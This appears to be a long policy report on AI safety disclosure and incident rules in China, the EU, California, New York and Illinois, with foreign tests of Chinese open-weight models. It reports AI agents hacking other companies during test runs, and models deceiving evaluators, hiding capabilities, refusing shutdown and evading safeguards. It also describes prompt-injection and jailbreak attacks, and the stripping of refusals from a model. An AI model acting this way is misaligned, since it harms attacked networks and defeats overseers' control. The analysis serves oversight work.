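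The filing work has created a small industry. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes online vendors who promise to guide companies through filing and safety firms that sell testing as a service. It also points to a public list of more than 6,000 approved companies. Trivium China, the consultancy that compiled the data, uses it in *Seeking the next DeepSeek* to study which companies build generative AI, where they are, in which sectors, and what foreign companies are doing in China. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about the makeup of the AI industry from the filing system, but the assessments themselves stay with the regulator, and the Measures require officials and assessors to keep any commercial secrets in them confidential.

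The duty to file depends on the service. A chatbot in China that runs on an open-weight model has to go through filing, but a developer that only posts weights for others to download might not be providing a service to the mainland public. In a paper that Concordia AI summarises, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, find that China lacks adequate means of assessing the risks of open-source models or tracking how they spread. They don't think such models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that this could change if capabilities jumped. They propose a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center, with stricter treatment for models that are more capable and spread more widely.

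### Incidents and emergencies

The 2023 Measures require providers that discover illegal content after launch to stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the relevant authority. This is a kind of incident duty, but illegal content triggers it, and a model that escaped a test environment would not necessarily have produced any.

Serious cyber incidents come under the Administrative Measures for National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since 1 November 2025. These rank incidents in four grades, using measures such as the services interrupted, the personal data leaked and the money lost. From the second-lowest grade upwards, the operator of the affected network has to report quickly:

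- Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power or finance networks, must tell their sector's regulator and the police within one hour. For the two highest grades, the regulator then has half an hour to alert the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security.
- Central government bodies have two hours to report to their own department's cybersecurity office.
- Other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration.

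Operators must also submit a full account within 30 days of finishing their response. All of these reports go to Chinese authorities, and the rules do not require anyone to publish them or share them with another country.

Whoever operates the affected network must report the incident within these short deadlines, so the duty would fall on a Chinese hospital that an AI agent had broken into. If a developer in Shanghai found that its agent had attacked a company in Brazil, it would clearly have to report this under Chinese rules only if the event also counted as an incident on its own network. A near miss during testing might not count as an incident even if it happened on that network. The system is well suited to informing Beijing of attacks on Chinese networks but not to identifying the model responsible.

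China's cybersecurity law previously covered foreign activities only if they harmed critical information infrastructure, but the revised law covers any foreign conduct that endangers Chinese networks, according to Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime*. This could give China grounds to act against an American company whose agent caused such an attack, though China would still have to discover the attack itself.

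Regulators have started to prepare specifically for AI emergencies. In late 2025, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that a leading standards body had released guidelines for AI emergency response. The guidelines set out basic procedures but mention frontier risks only briefly.

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* suggests how to add those risks. Chinese emergency management has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Under the proposal, developers would test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deployment and follow published safety policies that state in advance how they would respond to the results. The tests would serve prevention and warning, because they can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed. The paper argues that this is a reasonable way to carry out goals the Communist Party has already stated, and that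 the government already has the tools to make such policies mandatory.

The proposal is politically shrewd because Beijing would not have to copy an American institution or wait for a general AI law. Somebody would still have to set the thresholds, though Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines offer a starting point. Emergency systems also normally send warnings to officials, so a company could publish its policy, as the proposal recommends, but give its test results only to the state. That would improve safety in China but leave other governments unsure what the model can do.

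### Agents and Framework 3.0

China has so far relied heavily on warnings and technical guidance to respond to AI agents. Much of this came after one agent, OpenClaw, spread rapidly there in early 2026. On 5 February the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned through its vulnerability database that some versions had "relatively high security risks". In March the national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security then issued a guide to using the agent safely.

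The OpenClaw warnings were public disclosures that reached an unusually large audience. They show that Chinese agencies are willing to tell the public about an AI danger, at least when users can protect themselves by updating or configuring their software. Disclosing that a domestic model can find zero-days would be a harder decision, and the OpenClaw case provides no evidence of what the agencies would decide.

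After the warnings, TC260 drafted a practice guide for installing, using and removing OpenClaw, and Chinese standards bodies were also working on a national standard for agent security frameworks. In March TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, the Academy, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The group therefore brings together scientists who publish frontier-risk tests and agencies that could turn those tests into requirements. But TC260's priorities for 2026, published in April, were mostly about applications, including agent safety, humanlike services and the protection of personal data.

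China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. TC260 wrote it under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration, with 26 research institutes, universities and companies taking part. The first version concentrated on risks within AI systems and in their use. The second added principles for trustworthy AI and wider effects, such as effects on employment and ethics. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes the main change in 3.0 as a shift towards agents and robots that act on the world.

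Several passages cover dangers that American developers test for. The framework warns that models may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their capabilities and get around safeguards. It analyses cases in which models deceived tests or refused shutdown commands. It also names recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and asks developers to validate safety during training. An annex treats an agent somewhat like an employee. The agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human should approve its high-risk actions, and its operator should cancel its credentials when retiring it. The framework also introduces five risk levels, with more detailed rules to come for each industry.

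Its list of dangers is much broader than an American safety framework's and includes threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and the narrowing of what people see online. OhmyNews points to a clause that treats other countries' export controls, which can cut off supply chains, as a safety risk inherent in AI. A Chinese official and an American one could therefore agree that "AI safety" matters but disagree about whether American policy is one of the dangers.

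The framework is guidance. SemiAnalysis notes that it imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capabilities, and Zhao adds that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right of access to training. It could still lead to duties, because Chinese regulators use such frameworks to shape national standards, which then influence industry rules and how companies grade their own risks. The 2024 requirements for chatbots similarly went from a technical document to a national standard, and companies had to take them seriously because filing depended on them.

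| Instrument | Who reports to whom | On what | Binding? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 generative AI measures: assessment and filing | Providers of public services, to the Cyberspace Administration | Training data, algorithm and tests of content | Yes | That the service has registered |
| 2023 generative AI measures: illegal content | Providers, to the relevant authority | Illegal output and its correction | Yes | Nothing required |
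| Cyber-incident measures of 2025 | Network operators, to regulators or police | Serious incidents on their networks | Yes | Nothing required |
| AI emergency-response guidelines | No fixed duty | Procedures for emergencies | No | The guidelines |
| TC260's practice guide on OpenClaw | Nobody | Safe use of an agent | No | The guide |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Nobody | Risks and recommended safeguards | No | The framework |

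### Whether China regulates AI more than the United States

China has a national system for assessing and registering public chatbots, deadlines for reporting serious cyber incidents, and binding rules on labelling AI-generated content. The United States has no federal equivalent of the registration system. China Media Project cites a *Nature* opinion article arguing that China was leading the world in AI governance and that other countries should engage with it. It also cites a scientist who called DeepSeek the most regulated AI company in the world. The rules have also affected Chinese companies, most clearly in 2023, when they spent months waiting for approval.

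China Media Project rejects the conclusion that this makes Chinese models safer. Its staff easily got a DeepSeek model and an Alibaba chatbot to give instructions for making explosives and biological and chemical weapons, using a jailbreak that OpenAI had blocked long before. An informal test like this is weak evidence of how useful the instructions were. But it is a fair reason not to infer safety from the number of rules, especially since chatbots that have been through China's content tests should be good at refusing.

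The two views mostly concern different subjects. SemiAnalysis describes China's binding rules as governing applications and their effects on users, and newer rules do the same, including the ban on AI partners for minors reported in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. If regulation means control over what a chatbot tells the public, China has more of it. But suppose a developer in Beijing discovers during training that its model can write working zero-day exploits. It has not launched a service, so it has nothing to file, and no network has suffered an incident that it would have to report. Framework 3.0 recommends safety checks during training but does not require the company to report them. Separate rules from 2021 on reporting software vulnerabilities cover the flaws, not the model that found them. None of the instruments in the table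 clearly requires the company to tell even its own government what the model can do.

The government might still learn of a dangerous capability, because regulators could ask about it during a later filing and few Chinese companies would refuse an informal request. Z.ai's claim that it has a written policy of notifying a regulator, if accurate, would close the gap for one developer. Sheehan thinks that China's existing system is well placed to take on new threats. If the Party came to see AI-enabled cyberattacks as comparable to the political content it already polices, it could use its existing offices, test procedures and relationships with companies. A general AI law could add the duties more formally. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed that developers monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" throughout a model's life, but it is unclear whether or when the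 state will pass such a law.

A government without statutes can still do more than one that has them. In the same ChinaTalk discussion, the host, Jordan Schneider, said the first real global impact of government action on a model provider had come from Washington, when President Trump took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline. Although China had more rules, the Trump administration had intervened more dramatically against a frontier model, after what Sheehan described as months of stumbling.

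Missing rules cannot fully explain why Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. For years American developers had no binding duty to publish dangerous-capability tests, just as Chinese developers have none now, and the leading ones still published system cards. Part of the difference may be that a Chinese company has to satisfy its regulator about content, while American companies have had to answer questions from customers, researchers and the press about dangers that they themselves have publicised. A Chinese publication duty would probably raise the 3.6%, but the American record suggests that companies can also change without one.

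Chinese testers may find a way to share more before the law requires it. At the first meeting of TC260's new safety group, Zhou called for ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. Countries would first need to know which model each result belongs to, which the Academy leaves out of its published results.

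## European and American disclosure laws and how far they reach foreign developers

The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have turned parts of the voluntary safety frameworks into law. The European law can cover a Chinese developer with no office in Europe if it puts a large enough model on the market there. The size threshold in the American laws is ten times higher. The biggest Chinese models exceed the European threshold but fall well short of the American one, so the EU can demand test results from their developers that the three states cannot demand under their own laws.

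### Systemic-risk duties in the EU's AI Act

Among general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, the EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms of concern, including cyberattacks, models escaping human control, harmful manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Of these, companies' own safety frameworks usually cover the weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

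Article 51 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, uses training compute as a shortcut for identifying these models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and belongs in the class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. This partly makes up for the weakness of any compute threshold. In a July 2025 comment, the law firm Pinsent Masons cited DeepSeek as proof that a developer can reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

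Article 52 requires the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company that has planned a training run knows roughly how much computation it will take, so the two weeks may start well before release. The company can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this, and the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission finds a model that its developer did not report, it can designate it as a systemic-risk model. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

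According to a European Commission question-and-answer document, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Arab 48 adds that the evaluations include adversarial tests, or red-teaming.

Incident reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents does not cover this duty, because it deals with "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports that the Commission issued a reporting template for the most advanced models. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers software vulnerabilities in commercial products.

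The EU AI Act gives the AI Office far more information than it gives the public. Under Article 53, a provider has to document how it trained and tested its model, including the results of its evaluations, and give the documents to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Officials have to keep what they receive confidential. Companies that build products on the model get a description of its capabilities and limitations. The public gets a summary of the training content, which helps authors and publishers find out whether a company used their work but doesn't show whether the model could, for example, break into a hospital's network. As with Chinese filing, most of the information stays with the regulator, but the European regulator asks about dangerous capabilities while the Chinese one asks mostly about content.

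Foreign providers must also appoint a representative established in the Union before putting a model on the EU market, according to the text of Article 54 on the legal website RGPD. The representative checks that the provider has written its documentation and met its obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. A Chinese company's own representative could therefore be the first to alert the AI Office, though it may not notice much if it depends on the company for documents.

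Open-weight models face fewer requirements unless they are classed as posing systemic risk. Without that classification, a provider that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free licence does not need a representative or have to prepare documentation for regulators and other companies, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. A model with systemic risk loses these exemptions, and its provider must test it and report incidents whether or not its weights are public.

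### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out a good evaluation, so the EU published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the law.

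The Commission says in an FAQ on its enforcement powers that "most of the relevant providers" have signed. Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as examples from the official list. None of these is Chinese, but a Chinese developer could be among the other signatories. A signature would matter less than it did for the Seoul commitments, which apply only to companies that signed them. A Chinese company whose model had systemic risk would have to give the AI Office its evaluations even if it had never signed.

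### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the law the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York finalized its RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in the summer of 2026.

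The California, New York and Illinois laws all apply to "frontier developers". California uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. New York at first also required the computation to cost more than $100 million, but its final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely tracking the other two.

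"Large" frontier developers have further duties. California defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, and Illinois uses the same threshold for its audits. New York replaced a compute test for large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

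| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP | As in California | Largely as in the other two |
| Test for "large" developers | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue | Revenue above $500 million |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework, transparency reports with risk summaries, audit results |
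| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Who receives incident reports | A state office | Department of Financial Services | A state agency and the Attorney General |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

The framework is the same sort of document that companies promised at Seoul, but the law now requires large developers to publish one. It must explain how the company handles "catastrophic risk", which California's SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

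Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists what Illinois requires in a transparency report: the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages, the kinds of input and output it supports, its intended uses, and general restrictions on using it. A company could publish all of this without reporting any dangerous-capability tests. Only large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and they can put everything in a system card like those that leading American companies already publish. Still, the summaries are public, so foreign governments can read them. For readers outside Brussels, Illinois may require more useful disclosure than the EU does, although its law applies to fewer developers.

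Illinois and California set very different deadlines for reporting incidents. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident happened, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that found out at noon on 1 March would have to report by noon on 4 March in Illinois, but only by mid-March in California. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must also warn the police or a public safety authority within 24 hours. All these reports go to American authorities, even if the victims are in other countries.

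New York's RAISE Act also requires a large developer to file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement must give the developer's identity and contact details, plus its ownership if it is privately or closely held. This could be useful with offshore developers that have moved their headquarters and kept the same owners. The office that administers the act may also accept federal incident reporting rules in place of the state's own, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, so a company might not have to report twice if Congress passed a law.

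SaferAI found that outsiders struggle to hold companies to the text of their voluntary frameworks, a weakness that the Illinois audits address. From 1 January 2028, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they are following their frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They must also run an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns. An auditor could still approve a company that faithfully followed a weak framework, because companies write their own.

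### A Chinese open-weight model under each law

ChinaTalk (2026) reports that estimates by the research group Epoch AI put the training computation of the largest Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP as of 20 October 2026, and that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou trains a model of this size, publishes the weights under a free licence and earns little in the United States. Dividing the model's compute by each threshold gives the following results.

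| Law | Model's compute as a multiple of the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 | Presumed systemic risk, so all the duties apply |
| California SB 53 | 0.2 | No duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 0.2 | No duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | 0.2, if its threshold matches California's | No duties |

The company would cross the EU threshold about halfway through training. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, or earlier if it knew from the start how long the run would be. Before releasing the model in the EU, it would have to appoint a representative. It would also lose the open-weight exemptions and have to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. It could try to stay outside the Act by forbidding European use in its licence, though Europeans could still download the weights.

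The same company would not have to disclose anything in California, not even the model's release date, because it would not count as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

The revenue threshold therefore excludes fewer Chinese companies than it may seem to. The summaries of the laws refer to annual revenue without limiting it to sales in America, and Alibaba earns far more than $500 million. If Alibaba trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and released it in California, it could well have the same duties as Google. With a model that size, the start-up would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but as a smaller company it would not need a framework or a summary of its risk assessments.

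The final version of New York's act covers frontier models developed or operated in the state, according to MultiState. A Manhattan bank that ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers would arguably be operating it in New York, but the bank isn't the developer, and the developer may not know that the bank is using the model. Courts may eventually have to decide whether such use is enough to give the Chinese developer duties under New York law.

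The European result is more sensitive to errors in Epoch's estimate. The model would fall below the EU's threshold if the true figure were less than half the estimate, but would reach California's only if the figure were more than five times the estimate. Epoch's figure also describes only the largest Chinese models, and many others must be smaller. For these, the Commission would have to argue for systemic risk based on their capabilities.

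The estimate will go out of date, but perhaps not soon. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 27 November that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule and might slip into 2027, and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of that year. People familiar with the companies attributed the delays to American limits on chips rented abroad and better defences against distillation. The model that Z.ai released that week, GLM-5.4, builds on an existing one, and the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If so, capability is growing faster than compute, and a compute threshold will continue to miss those gains.

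ChinaTalk argues that counting FLOP also understates the capability of "mixture of experts" models, which developers short of computing power often use. These large models activate only a small part of their network for any one task, so training one takes less computation than training an ordinary model of the same size. China's draft export controls on AI models partly avoid this problem by also counting parameters.

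American export controls work against American states' disclosure laws. The controls help to keep Chinese developers short of chips, and the shortage keeps their models below the level at which the states would require disclosure. The developers did not have to move or hide anything to fall outside these laws, which does not fit well with the claim that companies seek out weak duties. Even so, Americans can download a capable model without any American law requiring its developer to tell them anything about it.

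A lower threshold would cover more Chinese models, but also many American ones well behind the frontier. States could instead adopt a power like the Commission's to designate models by their capabilities, though someone would then have to test foreign models to decide which ones qualified.

### What a regulator can do about downloaded weights

Suppose six months after the Hangzhou company publishes its weights, testers discover that the model can write working exploits for zero-days. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it. This could work within hours for a closed model, because everyone reaches it through the developer's servers. But the Hangzhou company could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Releasing a safer version would not help much either, because an attacker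 would keep the old one.

Regulators would have more success with legitimate businesses. European companies that offer the model to customers are easy to find and have reputations to protect, and the authorities could warn them or investigate their products. Those companies would also learn from a published designation that the Commission considered the model a systemic risk. This would reduce casual use but do little about a criminal group with a private copy.

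The threat of a fine could influence the developer's next release. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of it. The fine would be hard to collect if the company had no assets or paying customers in Europe. Alibaba and other companies with a large international business have more to lose.

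If a model's weights are open, the Commission can start testing it without using its power to request access. It would still need the developer to provide earlier test results and any information about unreleased versions.

The weeks before publication are therefore the most valuable, but the Act makes only partial use of them. The Commission learns from the early notification that a large model is coming, perhaps while the company is still training it, but Article 52 does not require the company to wait for an answer before publishing. To prevent an irreversible release, a regulator would have to read the notification, obtain the test results and act on them in whatever time the company left.

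### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models that were already on the market. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a graduated system that begins with requests for documents. The Commission's FAQ puts a milder step first, which it calls a technical compliance dialogue, and says the Commission may use its formal powers if dialogue isn't sufficient.

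The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. By August, he writes, the office expected companies to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied with its chapters in some other way.

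TVN24 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions on safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and those on copyright and training data to about twenty. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but Virkkunen's numbers fit better with the total of more than 30 that the Commission has confirmed. The Mondaq article also dates the requests to 29 August, although Euractiv had already reported them by 26 August.

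The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. Monitoring is difficult for developers of open-weight models, who can monitor their own service but not copies run by others. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation, because the models are now so advanced that assessing them takes expertise and time.

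The German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), reported on 9 October that Virkkunen had confirmed binding requests to several Chinese companies, as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic. She did not name the Chinese companies or say which questions they received. They may have been asked only about copyright. According to Mondaq, the companies asked only about copyright had neither published a proper training summary nor joined the informal dialogues, which could easily describe a Chinese developer with no staff in Brussels.

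By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48. If Chinese developers answered questions about safety, the AI Office may now know more about their testing than is publicly available outside China. A request does not establish that a company broke the law.

Separately, the AI Office was monitoring the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which is well short of opening a formal proceeding. MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* describes an internal document in which officials said they were watching the company closely over government surveillance, military applications and misuse by malicious actors.

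The furthest-reaching reported step is an investigation of two American companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) summarised the story three days later. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these attacks, because they happened during test runs and much of the Act concerns models that a company puts on the European market. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the Act does not cover such tests, an unreleased Chinese model that broke into a European company during a test could also fall outside it.

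The OpenAI case also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a duty to report incidents worked. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But Brando Benifei, who was responsible for the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. These accounts could both be true if the notice arrived after the post, in which case the EU would have gained little from its legal right to be told.

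The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement. The Commission can also get information from whistleblowers who work with model providers, through a secure reporting channel, and from companies that build on a model, which can complain about its developer through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026). A German software company that built a product on Chinese weights and was told nothing about the model's limitations could use the complaints channel.

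Virkkunen's approach may discourage some of the openness that the Act depends on. She told dpa that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous. That is sensible advice about release, but a developer that expects to lose the European market over an alarming test result has a reason to test less or describe the result more mildly. Developers that publish their weights have particular reason to worry, because anyone can repeat their tests and compare the results.

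## The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, tested abroad after release

In the summer of 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and published how well each could attack software and networks. Z.ai had published no such results for GLM-5.2, and people had been downloading the model for about three weeks by the date on CAISI's report.

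### What a developer gives up with the weights

The provider of a closed model handles every request on its own servers, so it can screen requests, look for suspicious patterns, ban a user, repair a safeguard that someone has defeated, or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that all of these measures depend on controlling access, so a developer that publishes the weights loses them permanently. Removing the model's remaining refusals may reduce its ability only slightly. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals in a copy of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and that the copy could still do most of its normal work.

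Other companies can replace some of these safeguards for their own customers. For example, a cloud company that offers GLM-5.2 as a service can add filters and watch for misuse.

A developer could instead reduce the dangerous ability itself before publishing. Moonshot said on 24 October that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it still planned to release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Removing the model's refusals wouldn't restore an ability it lacks, although further training might.

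Open weights also have benefits that a closed service can't fully match. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to a particular job, and no provider can change or retire it while they depend on it. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, testers downloaded the weights and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set up the model correctly. They then measured its general and cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking, and refusals. Z.ai had reported scores only for general capabilities.

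The table gives five of CAISI's nine capability tests. Mythos Preview is the Anthropic model that the company restricted because of its hacking ability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive: capture-the-flag problems | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
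| FrontierScience: olympiad science problems | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |

GLM-5.2 matched the American models in mathematics but scored little more than a third as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model gets an unpatched version of the engine and the patch, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 steps, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% means it completed about a fifth of the steps, and doesn't measure how often it could take over a browser.

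Sivesind (2026), in the trade publication *Alert*, wrote that GLM-5.2 had roughly matched Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities, citing tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal. ExploitBench starts after someone has found the vulnerability, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with this claim. A model could be nearly as good as Mythos at spotting a flaw in code and much worse at turning it into an attack.

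To estimate how far GLM-5.2 was behind, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's scale, a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points above a task's difficulty should therefore succeed about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

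CAISI ran the capability tests on American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so the scores may overstate how much more useful the public version of Opus 4.8 would be to an attacker than GLM-5.2.

To test for misuse, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions from a private set. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2 was more willing than the American models to answer, but doesn't establish that it could help someone make a weapon.

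CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. Defenders also build exploits to test their own systems, and a model can't easily distinguish them from attackers, so one that refused all such work would be less useful to defenders.

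GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI also used an automated system to develop attacks against each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This resistance helps protect a company that lets the model read its email, but it doesn't stop a user from using the model to attack someone else.

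CAISI's main caveat is that anyone who hosts GLM-5.2 can get around its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks. CAISI tested the model with its refusals intact, so it treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. The American models in the comparison also had the filters their developers add for the public, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards from its training, as it would on a private server. CAISI did not test Z.ai's hosted service, which may have had more protection.

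### How far open-weight models are behind

In July, UK AISI studied how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models at cyberattacks. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways. The first used 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technical novice to that of an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

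The second, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts and started with access to the network.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. These two results give the study's headline gap of four to seven months. UK AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

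| Open-weight model | Tester | What the tester compared | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
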